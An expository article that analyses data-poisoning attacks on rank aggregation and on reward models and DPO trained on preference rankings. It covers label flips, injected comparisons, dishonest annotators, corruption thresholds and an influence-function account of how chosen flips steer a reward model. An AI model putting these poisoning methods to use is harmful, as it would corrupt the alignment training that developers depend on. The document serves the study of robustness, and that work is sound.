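# Do Poisoning Results for Rank Aggregation Carry Over to Neural Reward Models Trained on k-Way Rankings?

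## What changes when a learned function takes the place of a list of scores?

Rank aggregation combines many comparisons or rankings of a fixed set of items, such as chess players, election candidates, films or language models, into one score or position per item. A reward model does a related job in the training of language models. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and developers train it to give higher numbers to the responses people prefer. Both usually rely on the same statistical model of preference, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. However, rank aggregation produces a list with one entry per item, while reward modelling produces a function that can score any text, including text nobody has judged.

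Anyone who can change the comparisons can try to change the result, whether that result is a list of scores or a learned reward model. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* that someone attacking a ranking may want to put a product at the top of a recommendation list or help a candidate win an election. Someone attacking a reward model would want to influence how a language model behaves.

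### Two models of preference

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a score uᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a score difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives nearly one. Since the probability depends only on the difference, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Equivalently, each item i has a positive strength e^(uᵢ), and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength.

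If three items A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, their scores are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. A beats B with probability 4/6, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. The judge picks the best item, each with probability proportional to its strength, then the best of those left, and so on. For a ranking of k items the probability is a product of k − 1 such choices:

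P(1st, 2nd, …, kth) = ∏ (j = 1 to k − 1) of e^(u of jth) / [e^(u of jth) + … + e^(u of kth)].

In the example, the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%. The reverse order has probability 1/7 × 2/6, or about 5%. The probabilities of the three orders that put A ahead of B add up to 2/3, the Bradley–Terry figure for that pair, so the two models agree.

Neither model fits every set of preferences. If a group of judges prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no list of scores can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training then targets the closest preferences the model can express. So even clean data can leave an error that more data cannot remove, and it would be a mistake to attribute that error to an attacker.

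### Fitting a list, fitting a function

The standard way to fit either model is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the recorded results were most probable. With one free score per item, that means maximising the sum, over all N comparisons, of

log σ(u of the winner − u of the loser).

Repeated votes limit how much one reversed vote can change the fitted gap between two items. If A beat B in 200 of 300 comparisons, the gap is log(200/100) = 0.69, and an attacker who reverses one of A's wins lowers it to log(199/101) = 0.68. If A won two of three comparisons, the same reversal changes the gap from 0.69 to −0.69. With only one comparison, the fit has no finite solution because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens, and reversing that result sends the gap towards infinity in the other direction.

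*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general conditions in terms of the comparison graph, whose nodes are the items and whose edges join items that have been compared. The graph must be connected, because otherwise its separate parts have no common scale. Ford (1957) also showed that finite scores exist only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that beat something in the other. An undefeated item violates this condition. Statisticians usually address the problem with regularisation, a penalty on large scores.

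A reward model replaces the list u₁, …, uₙ by a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y. The function has parameters θ, and every prompt and response shares them. The likelihood keeps its shape. Each comparison now contributes

log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

where w is the winning response and l the losing one, and training adjusts θ instead of individual scores.

The case that theorists can handle best is linear. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a fixed feature vector φ(x, y), a list of d numbers that describes the prompt and response together, and set r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). In practice φ can be what a pre-trained language model computes just before its last layer. The chance that w beats l becomes

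σ(θ·[φ(x, w) − φ(x, l)]),

so a comparison enters the fit only through its feature difference, the winner's feature vector minus the loser's.

Rank aggregation is the special case of this in which each item has its own coordinate. The feature vector of item i is then eᵢ, with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. These one-hot features make d equal to n, the number of items. Since θ·eᵢ is the i-th entry of θ and the feature difference is eᵢ − eⱼ, the formula above becomes σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with θ in place of u.

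A theorem that holds for all linear rewards also holds for rank aggregation, which is the special case with one-hot features, but a result for rank aggregation does not necessarily hold for other linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues observe that most theoretical work on ranking treats the rewards of different items as unrelated. One-hot features build in that assumption because each item has its own parameter, and only comparisons link the items. When items share features, a comparison that raises one weight raises the score of every response that has the corresponding feature, whatever the prompt.

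Linear rewards are a simplification. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT project kept training the features φ along with the rest of the reward model. A proof that assumes fixed features applies when only the last layer is retrained, and is only a guide to what happens when the other layers are trained too.

### What a reward model is for

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. This recipe is now one part of a longer training process, but it is still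 the main way human preferences enter that process.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the best-known example of a neural reward model trained on k-way rankings. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of k responses to the same prompt is a k-way label. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 training prompts, and the team turned each ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implies, a step called rank breaking. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model that had its final layer removed and output a single number.

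Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of the third step: high reward, minus β times a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from its starting point π_ref. The exact solution is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

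r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. This leaves a Bradley–Terry likelihood in which the language model's own probabilities serve as the reward, and developers can maximise it directly. There is also a Plackett–Luce version for whole rankings. Skipping the reward model removes a stage of training, but DPO is still exposed to bad preference data because it fits the same kind of comparison with the same kind of likelihood and shared parameters.

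### Groups that never meet

Rank aggregation and reward modelling also work from very different data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which people vote between the answers of two language models. The items ranked in Chatbot Arena are 130 models, with more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical preference dataset for reward modelling, the items are responses, and each is compared with one other response once, so N responses come with about N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of N items reliably takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The reward-modelling data fall short of that, and the problem is solvable only because the reward model uses features of the responses.

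Rankings of several responses improve the count a little. HelpSteer, a public dataset, has four responses to each prompt, and a single annotator rated each response, according to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*. With k = 4 every response meets three others. But it never meets a response to a different prompt. For two prompts with four responses each, the comparison graph looks like this:

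```
      Prompt 1                 Prompt 2

      a ───── b                e ───── f
      │ \   / │                │ \   / │
      │   X   │                │   X   │
      │ /   \ │                │ /   \ │
      c ───── d                g ───── h
```

Each group of four responses has all six of its possible edges, but there are no edges between the two groups, out of sixteen possible. A dataset with 33,000 prompts has 33,000 of these disconnected groups. Comparing only responses to the same prompt is customary, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to comparisons between different prompts, and Sun and colleagues argue that developers should collect such comparisons.

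Suppose we ignored the features and fitted one free score per response to such data (what follows is my own derivation). The likelihood would split into a separate sum for each prompt, so a false ranking of a, b, c and d could not affect the scores of e, f, g and h. Within its own group, however, a false ranking would set the whole order if it were the only one, because no other ranking would contradict it. With a single ranking, the top response is undefeated, so Ford's condition fails and the fit has no finite solution. Regularisation restores finite scores, but every prompt with a single ranking then gets the same four numbers, assigned in the order the annotator chose.

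Unlike a list of scores, a reward model uses shared parameters to score responses across prompts. Thousands of honest rankings on other prompts can therefore outweigh a false one, because similar responses there pull the same weights the other way. But a false ranking can also change scores on prompts the attacker never touched. Because sharing parameters has both effects, it is not obvious in advance whether a reward model is more or less vulnerable to poisoning than a list of scores.

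In a connected graph, the comparisons determine the scores except for a single constant that can be added to all of them. The drawing has two separate islands, one per prompt, so each has its own undetermined constant. Rafailov and colleagues show that such prompt-wide shifts change neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy for the penalised training goal. But the shifts do matter to developers who use scores to choose training data from a pool of many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without a target for each prompt's average score. The model without the target ordered slightly more same-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the pool had ratings 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. An attack that changed only these prompt-wide constants would not affect any same-prompt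 accuracy figure.

### Ways to corrupt the data

A label flip reverses the recorded winner of an existing comparison without changing the texts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) treats it as one of the two standard attacks on preference data. The attacker is limited to the feature differences of pairs already in the dataset, and a flip can only reverse the direction in which a pair pushes θ.

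With k-way labels, the natural unit of corruption is the whole ranking. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper, tests this on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, by artificially corrupting the rankings and checking how well the trained model reproduces clean rankings on held-out prompts. An altered ranking is still a ranking, so it contains no cycles, whereas flipping pairs separately can create them. For example, reversing only the order of a and d in the ranking a, b, c, d leaves records in which a beats b, b beats d and d beats a, which no single ranking could produce.

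Data injection, the other standard attack, adds new data. In rank aggregation, this means more votes on items already in the list, and Ma and colleagues model attackers who can insert, delete or flip such votes. In reward modelling, the attacker can also write new prompts and responses, and so choose the feature differences. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) assumes the extreme case, in which the attacker can produce a pair with any feature difference. A real attacker is more limited, because they have to find actual text with the desired features, but they still have a freedom that attackers lack when the items are fixed.

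Dishonest annotators need no access to the stored data, because they supply the false labels themselves. About 40 contractors labeled data for InstructGPT, so one of them would have been about 2.5% of the workforce. One dishonest voter has little effect on the comparison between two Arena models with thousands of votes, but a dishonest annotator supplies all the preference data for a prompt that no one else ranked. A poison rate, the corrupted share of the data, therefore means little unless we know whether it is a share of pairs, rankings or people.

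All of these attacks are somewhat harder to detect because honest labelers often disagree about which response in a pair is better. The InstructGPT labelers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so a single flipped label does not look out of place.

The purpose of an attack also changes. Ma and colleagues point out that rank aggregation has no test phase. It combines the comparisons once, and the resulting list is the final output. A reward model later scores responses that did not exist when the annotators made their rankings, and an attacker may care only about those responses.

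For lists of scores, theorists know a good deal about how much corruption a ranking can withstand, how the shape of the comparison graph affects that limit, and which estimators are most robust. How much of this still holds when all the scores come from one set of shared parameters, the comparisons form thousands of unconnected groups, and the attacker may be able to add items as well as votes?

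## How much corruption can rank aggregation withstand?

In theory, a purpose-built method can recover a ranking as long as fewer than half of the voters are dishonest, given a very large number of votes and an attacker who can't choose which pairs the false votes fall on. An attacker who can choose the pairs needs to corrupt only a quarter of each item's comparisons to prevent recovery, and in poorly connected data, corrupting a single pair can be enough.

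### Every cut needs a clean majority

Agarwal et al. (2020) began the study of this problem for the Bradley–Terry model in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*. In their setup, each edge of the comparison graph is labelled with the share of L honest votes that each of its two items won. An attacker who knows the true scores and all the honest data can then change labels, delete edges and add new edges with any label. The attacker fully controls each corrupted edge, and all other edges keep their honest labels.

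A cut divides the items into two groups, and the edges that cross it are the comparisons between the groups. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes on each pair, the true scores are identifiable exactly when strictly more clean edges than corrupted edges cross every cut.

Their example has five items with strengths 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, each divided by 70. Item 5 is the best and item 1 the worst. The attacker wants to promote items 1 and 2, and changes only the edges between those two and the rest:

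| Pair | Chance that the first item wins | Label after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

All seven labels now fit the strengths 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12, again divided by 70. Item 2 ranks first, and item 1, previously last, ranks second. The attacker has doubled the strengths of items 1 and 2 and multiplied the others by 4/7. Ratios within each group stay the same, so the four honest labels fit the false strengths as well as they fitted the true ones. Because all the labels are consistent with each other, no consistency test can reveal the attack.

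Scores are the logarithms of the strengths, so the attacker has raised one group's scores by log 3.5, or about 1.25, relative to the other's. An attacker who controls all the edges between two groups can set this gap to any value.

The attacker didn't need to change all three edges. If only the labels on edges 1–3 and 2–4 were changed, the honest label on edge 1–4 would be the only one that disagreed with the false strengths (own calculation), so anyone who trusted the majority would conclude that edge 1–4 was the corrupted one.

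The proof that a clean majority is enough is by contradiction. Suppose two different sets of strengths each fitted most of the edges across every cut. We can group the items into classes so that both sets give the same ratio of strengths for any two items in the same class. At most one of the sets can fit any given edge between two classes, so they can't both fit most of the edges across the cut that separates one class from the rest. This contradicts the assumption.

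Checking the condition directly is impractical because even 50 items have about 560 trillion cuts. The condition also shows that the overall poison rate can be a poor measure of the danger. For example, suppose two sports leagues have 50 teams each, and every team plays all the others in its league and one team from the other league (own example). That makes 2,500 pairs, of which 50 are between leagues. An attacker who corrupts 25 of those 50, or 1% of all pairs, makes it impossible to tell how the leagues compare, even though no team has more than one corrupted pair. Agarwal and colleagues make the general point that when dense groups are joined by few edges, an attacker may need to corrupt only about one in n of each item's edges.

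A single item can also be a weak point, even in a complete graph. If voters compare all 4,950 pairs among 100 items, each item has 99 edges. Corrupting 50 of one item's edges hides its true position, and those 50 are again only about 1% of all edges.

In two existing datasets, GIF and YouTube, Agarwal and colleagues found cuts so sparse that one corrupted edge breaks the condition. They had to run their experiments on data extracted from full rankings, because a full ranking compares every pair.

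### A quarter of each item's edges

The condition is simpler for a random graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each pair of items is connected independently with probability p. If p is at least a large enough multiple of log n / n, every cut has close to the expected number of edges, so an attacker has no sparse cuts to exploit. Agarwal and colleagues let the attacker corrupt at most a share γ of each item's edges. With high probability, the true scores are identifiable if γ is below 1/4, and an attacker can make them unidentifiable if γ is above 1/4.

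To see where the quarter comes from, take a cut with s items on its smaller side. About s(n − s)p edges cross it. Each of the s items has about np edges in total, so the attacker can corrupt at most γsnp of the crossing edges. To reach half of them, the attacker needs

γ ≥ (1 − s/n) / 2.

An attacker must corrupt nearly half of an item's edges to isolate it in a large graph. Isolating a tenth of the items requires corrupting 45% of each one's edges, and splitting the items into equal halves requires only 25%. In an even split, only half of an item's edges lead to the other side, and the attacker needs to corrupt half of those. Agarwal and colleagues also check that the attacker can spread the corrupted edges so that the items on the other side stay within the limit as well.

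This makes it easy to verify a proposed answer. Below the threshold, the true scores are the only ones that agree with more than three quarters of the edges at every item. Finding them is harder. The efficient algorithm in the paper, which removes edges that create contradictions around cycles, has a proven tolerance of

γ ≤ log(np) / (125 log n),

where np is the average degree, the number of other items that a typical item meets. With 1,000 items and an average degree of 100, this comes to about 0.5%. Even if voters compare every pair, the figure stays below 1/125, or 0.8%. On the sparsest graphs the theory covers, where the average degree is around log n, the tolerance shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

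Within its limit, the algorithm's error scales as √(log n / L), the best known rate for honest data. The limit seems pessimistic. In simulations with 50 items and corruption rates from 5% to 25%, the algorithm's error stayed flat until the rate became too large, while the errors of two standard estimators grew steadily. Still, the fraction of a percent that Agarwal and colleagues could guarantee for a practical method is far below the quarter, which applies to any method with unlimited computing time.

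### Dishonest voters on every pair

When thousands of people vote, it is unlikely that any pair attracts only honest voters. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) therefore divides the voters, rather than the pairs, into honest and dishonest. A share f of the voters is dishonest, and their votes can appear on every pair. They know the true strengths, the honest votes and the ranking method, and they can coordinate. Honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model.

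Datar and colleagues begin with Rank Centrality, a standard method based on a random walk between items. At each step, the walk is more likely to move to a neighbouring item if that neighbour often beats the current one. The long-run share of time spent at an item estimates its strength. On honest data, the error goes to zero as votes accumulate.

Dishonest voters can prevent this with a crude strategy, which is always to vote for the weaker item. Let b be the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, and let p = C log n / n. For some sets of strengths, the relative error of Rank Centrality is then, with high probability, at least

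[C log n / (2√b + b + 2bC log n)] × [(b − 1) / (8√2 · b(b + 1))] × f.

The first factor approaches 1/(2b) as the number of items grows. For b = 2, the whole bound is only about 0.0037f (own calculation), but neither more votes nor more items reduce it. Rank Centrality therefore has no safe rate of corruption, because any fixed share of dishonest voters leaves a permanent error.

The damage in simulations was much larger than this bound. With 200 items and 100 votes per pair, Rank Centrality's ranking had almost no correlation with the true one when about 30% of voters used this strategy.

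A single pair shows why (own calculation). Suppose a fraction f of voters are dishonest and always choose B, while honest voters choose A over B with probability P. A's share of the votes is then (1 − f)P, which falls below one half once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2P). This takes 44% of voters if P is 0.9 but only 17% if P is 0.6, and the figure approaches zero as P approaches one half. Dishonest voters do less harm if they reverse an honest judgment instead, because A's share is then (1 − f)P + f(1 − P), which stays above one half as long as they are a minority. Earlier work on adversarial ranking by Suh, Tan and Zhao assumed this milder behaviour.

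If the votes are anonymous and we see only the total for each pair, no method can fully repair the damage. Suppose A wins 54% of the votes against B, and we know that 10% of voters are dishonest. Honest voters may prefer A 60% of the time, with every dishonest voter against A, or only 48.9% of the time, with every dishonest voter for A. Both cases give the same 54%, so we can't tell which item honest voters prefer.

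Datar and colleagues get around this by tracking who cast each vote. Each voter compares one item with many others, and their method removes voters whose answers lean too far from the median before it runs Rank Centrality. They prove that the error then goes to zero as the numbers of items and votes grow, provided that f is at most (1 − ε)/2 for a fixed ε > 0. The required number of votes per pair grows as 1/ε², so tolerating 49% dishonest voters takes 625 times as many votes per pair as tolerating 25%.

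Recovery is impossible once at least half of the voters are dishonest. Suppose honest voters follow one set of strengths, and an equal number of dishonest voters behave exactly as honest voters would under another set. The votes would look the same if the two groups swapped roles. When the two sets of strengths are far apart, no answer can be close to both, so no method can succeed with probability above one half in every case.

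The positive result applies only in the limit of enormous datasets. The proven bound on the relative error is

480 · b^(5/2) · max(log n / L, √(log log n / log n)).

With a million items this is more than 200, whereas assigning zero strength to every item would give an error of 1. By the paper's calculation, the faster version of the method behaves exactly like Rank Centrality until there are more than 10²¹ items, so Datar and colleagues loosened its settings for their experiments. It then had about half the error of Rank Centrality under the attack that hurt it most.

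### Why a quarter and a half don't conflict

The one-quarter figure is a share of each item's edges, chosen by the attacker, while the one-half figure is a share of voters, whom the organisers assign to pairs at random. In both models, the attacker needs about half of the evidence that connects one group of items to another.

An attacker who chooses which edges to corrupt can concentrate them all on one cut that splits the items evenly. Only half of each item's edges cross that cut, so corrupting a quarter of the edges is enough to control half of it. Dishonest voters can't concentrate like this if the organisers assign voters to pairs at random. Their share of the votes is then about the same across every cut, so they control half of a cut only when they are half of all voters. If voters could pick their own pairs, a dishonest minority could gather on one cut, and the theorem that tolerates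 nearly half of voters being dishonest would no longer apply.

Converting a share of dishonest voters into a share of corrupted edges can greatly overstate the corruption. Datar and colleagues consider counting an edge as corrupted if it has even one dishonest voter. With 100 votes per pair and 1% dishonest voters, about 63% of edges would then count as corrupted (own calculation), well over the threshold of a quarter. But on a typical corrupted edge only one or two votes in a hundred are false, which moves the label by a percentage point or two at most, while the theorem for edges allows the attacker to set the label to anything.

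### How far a consensus ranking moves

These thresholds concern the recovery of the true scores, but how far an attacker can move the final ranking often matters more. A small error in the scores may leave the ranking unchanged, or it may reverse the order of two items with close scores.

*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) uses a breakdown function to measure how much corruption rank aggregation can withstand. For each distance δ, the function gives the smallest amount of corruption that can move the result by at least δ. The distance between two rankings is the share of item pairs that they put in opposite orders. The result is usually the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the smallest average distance from the votes.

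With only two items, the consensus is the majority's choice. If 55% of voters prefer A, an attacker has to change just over 5% of the votes to reverse it, and if 95% prefer A, just over 45%. So the amount of corruption a consensus can withstand depends on how strongly the honest voters agree, and no single percentage applies to every dataset.

For more items, Goibert and colleagues derive an upper bound from an attack that replaces some copies of the consensus ranking with its exact reverse. In an example with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution of rankings reversed more than half of the pairs. A small change can reverse the whole consensus when honest rankings are spread almost uniformly, but only a large attack has any effect when nearly everyone submits the same ranking.

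An intermediate case matters for products competing with close rivals. Suppose nearly all voters submit one of two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items. An attacker needs little corruption to swap those two items, but much more to move the consensus any further. Goibert and colleagues suggest declaring ties between such items, which makes the result less detailed but harder to change.

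Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, give guarantees in the other direction, for rules that are easier to compute. One of these is Copeland's rule, which scores each item by the number of pairwise majorities it wins minus the number it loses. They work out the guarantee for votes from a Mallows model, in which every pair that a ranking reverses relative to a central ranking multiplies its probability by φ. At φ = 0 all voters agree, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. The consensus can't change as long as the corrupted share of voters is below

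(1 − φ) / [2(1 + φ)√(2n(n − 1))].

For seven items and φ = 0.6, the guarantee for Copeland's rule covers corruption of about 1.4% of voters. The rule's true tolerance is much higher (own calculation). Under the same model, 62.5% of voters agree with the central ranking's order of two neighbouring items, so an attacker has to change 12.5% of the voters to overturn that majority. This threshold is the same for any number of items, so the shrinking of the guarantee as the list grows comes from the method of proof, not from a weakness in the rule. In simulations with 3,000 voters, some of whom submitted the reversed ranking, both Copeland's rule and the Borda rule, which averages positions, withstood much more corruption than their guarantees cover.

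### How many false votes a lead survives

People who run a public leaderboard have a limited number of votes and don't know how many are false. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes publishing a number B with every claim that one model beats another. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, either the claim is correct or an attacker has corrupted more than B votes. The guarantee holds whenever someone reads the leaderboard, even if the attacker watches the published numbers and corrupts votes in a burst.

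B depends on the leader's margin. If the leader wins a share ½ + δ of the votes, each additional vote raises B by up to about 2δ when the attacker can only add forged votes, and by up to about δ when the attacker can flip votes after seeing them. With a win share of 55% and 10,000 votes, B can reach around 1,000 forged votes or 500 label flips. A flip changes the margin twice as much as a forged vote because it removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Khosravi and Huo prove that no valid method can do substantially better. In the example of anonymous voting with a win share of 54%, any such certificate could tolerate at most about 8% forged votes, so a dishonest share of 10% leaves the order in doubt.

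On 1.8 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, the leads between clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many flipped votes. The closest of the four pairs tracked over time withstood about 200 forged votes. Neither order between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be certified when the claims covered all the pairs at once.

Ordinary confidence intervals are much easier to manipulate. Khosravi and Huo replayed attacks on pairs of models in which the attacker promoted the slightly worse one. With a burst of 100 forged votes, a standard interval recomputed as votes arrived supported the false order in 40% of replays. With 400 forged votes, it did so in every replay.

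### Honest votes on the wrong pairs

An adversary can also do harm without falsifying votes, by influencing which pairs people vote on. In a semi-random model, the votes are honest and every pair has at least a base probability p of entering the data, but the adversary can raise that probability for any pairs it chooses. *Top-$K$ ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) examines this problem for maximum likelihood, and *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) extends the analysis to Rank Centrality.

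With unlimited votes per pair, this adversary would be powerless, because every edge is clean and the cut condition holds in any connected graph. But extra comparisons can make the estimates worse when votes are limited. If one group of items has far more comparisons among its own members than with outsiders, the random walk in Rank Centrality tends to get stuck inside the group. The walk is then slow to settle on how the group compares with the rest, and small random errors in the few connecting edges have a large effect. The spectral gap measures how quickly the walk's position stops depending on where it started, and adding an edge to a graph can reduce this gap.

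Lee and colleagues show that if the gap stays above a constant g, and no item's comparisons are too unevenly distributed, the largest error in any strength, relative to the largest strength, is at most

(c₁/g + c₂) · √(log n / (npL)),

with high probability, for constants c₁ and c₂. Apart from the constants, this matches the result for uniform sampling. The condition holds, for instance, when items fall into a fixed number of groups and comparisons within a group are only a constant factor more common than comparisons between groups, as long as the graph is dense enough.

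If the gap collapses, the remedy is to give less weight to over-represented pairs. Suitable weights exist because the data always contain a hidden subset that looks like a uniform sample, and the adversary has only added to it. Lee and colleagues prove that an efficient choice of weights restores the usual accuracy if each item meets at least about √n others. Their bound is weaker for sparser graphs. The proof also requires at least 10,240h² votes per pair, where h is an upper limit on the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. For h = 2 this is about 41,000 votes per pair, while Chatbot Arena's 1.8 million votes average about 220 per possible pair of its 129 models.

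The weights also helped in simulations with far fewer items (30 to 135) and much looser conditions on the graph. One test split the items into three equal groups, with every possible comparison within the first group and between the first and second, but few comparisons elsewhere. As the number of items grew, the unweighted gap shrank towards zero and the weighted method's advantage in accuracy increased. Lee and colleagues point out that the adversary in this model need not be malicious. The same skew appears when researchers add items halfway through a study, because there has been more time to compare the original items with each other.

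## How does one corrupted comparison change scores on untouched prompts?

For a linear reward, a short formula approximates how a false comparison changes scores on other prompts. The change depends on how much the features of the falsely compared pair overlap with those of the pair being scored, and on how tightly the honest data constrains the model in the directions they share.

### The push from one flip

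Training minimises a loss, which here is the negative of the log-likelihood. Let z be the feature difference of a training pair, winner minus loser, and let p = σ(θ·z) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. The pair adds −log σ(θ·z) to the loss. The gradient of that term, meaning its slope with respect to each parameter, is

−(1 − p)z.

Training moves θ against the gradient, so the pair pushes θ along z with strength 1 − p. If the model already gives the winner a probability of 0.95, the strength is only 0.05.

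After a label flip, the same pair pushes the other way with strength p, and its gradient is +pz. The flip has therefore changed the gradient by

pz + (1 − p)z = z.

The probability p cancels, so the change is the same whatever the current parameters are. Yang and colleagues prove this for a simplified form of DPO in which fixed features determine the language model's probabilities. The shift is then βz, where β is the strength of DPO's penalty. They also prove it for linear reward models, where the shift is z.

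An attacker who knows the features can thus calculate how each flip will change the gradient before training starts, and the effects of several flips add up. To make training end at a chosen θ, the attacker needs a set of pairs whose flips together cancel the gradient of the clean loss there. Finding the smallest such set is a hard combinatorial problem in general, and for some datasets Yang and colleagues can certify that no small set exists.

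The researchers tested the idea on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They picked seven labels to flip, computed the target those flips would produce, and ran two search algorithms to find them. Both found all seven. Retraining on the flipped data moved the model's response probabilities about 0.224 away from those of a cleanly trained model, while the distance to the target was about 0.012. The test confirms the algebra and the search, but its target was computed from known flips and so was certain to be reachable. There may be no set of flips that reaches a target an attacker chooses.

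Flipping a label also changes the scores more than deleting the comparison does (own derivation). Deletion removes a push of strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the original label, whereas a flip changes the push by 1. If the model predicts the original label with 95% confidence, the flip has 20 times the effect of deletion.

### How far an unseen pair moves

Clean training stops where the total gradient is zero. After the flip, the gradient at that point is z, so θ has to move until the total is zero again. The distance depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures this:

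H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and λ is the strength of any penalty on large weights. To first order, moving θ by Δθ changes the gradient by HΔθ, which gives

Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹z.

If v is the feature difference of a pair outside the training data, the gap between its two scores is θ·v, and the flip changes that gap by about

−vᵀH⁻¹z.

Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reward models, estimating what happens when a comparison gets slightly more or less weight. Substituting the shift from a flip gives the formula above.

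Suppose H = 10·I, so that the loss curves equally in both of two feature directions. About 40 evenly split comparisons along each feature would produce this, since each adds ½ × ½ = ¼. An attacker flips a pair with feature difference (1, 0.2):

| Pair | Feature difference | Change in score gap |
|---|---|---|
| The flipped pair | (1, 0.2) | −0.104 |
| Unseen pair A | (1, 0) | −0.1 |
| Unseen pair B | (−0.2, 1) | 0 |

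Pair A's score gap moves almost as far as the flipped pair's, even though pair A may belong to a prompt on a different subject. If pair A's two responses had equal scores before, the first one's chance of winning drops from 50% to 47.5%. Pair B's gap doesn't change because its feature difference is perpendicular to the flipped pair's.

The even spread of the data partly protects pair B. If only four comparisons constrain the second feature instead of 40, the diagonal entries of H are 10 and 1, and the same flip moves pair B by −0.18 (own calculation). This happens even though the flipped pair differs only slightly in the second feature, because few uncorrupted comparisons now constrain that feature's weight.

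The formula is very accurate for one flip and less accurate for many. With 40 comparisons along the first feature, split 20 to 20, and no penalty, one flip makes the split 19 to 21. The exact change in the gap is log(19/21) = −0.1001, and the formula gives −0.1 (own calculation). Ten flips change the gap by log(10/30) = −1.10, and the formula gives −1.0. The formula underestimates the larger attack because p(1 − p) falls as predictions move away from even odds, which lowers the curvature.

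Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that avoids this approximation. If the loss has curvature of at least m everywhere and in every direction, the distance between the trained θ and the target is at most the length of the remaining gradient divided by m. For a single flip, this means θ moves by at most the length of z divided by m. Without further assumptions, though, only the penalty λ guarantees a positive m, because p(1 − p) can be arbitrarily close to zero. When the penalty is weak, the bound allows very large movements.

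### What the formula gives for a list of scores

The feature difference of items i and j under one-hot features is eᵢ − eⱼ. Leaving out the penalty, H then becomes the weighted Laplacian of the comparison graph (own derivation). The weight of an edge is

wᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of votes on that pair. Each diagonal entry of the Laplacian is the total weight at one item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight between two items. The matrix has no ordinary inverse because a constant added to every score changes nothing, but fixing one score in each connected group solves the problem.

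For a pair connected only by its own votes, the formula gives a change of −1/w. In the earlier example of 200 wins in 300 comparisons, w is 300 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 66.7, so the formula gives −0.015, which matches the exact change.

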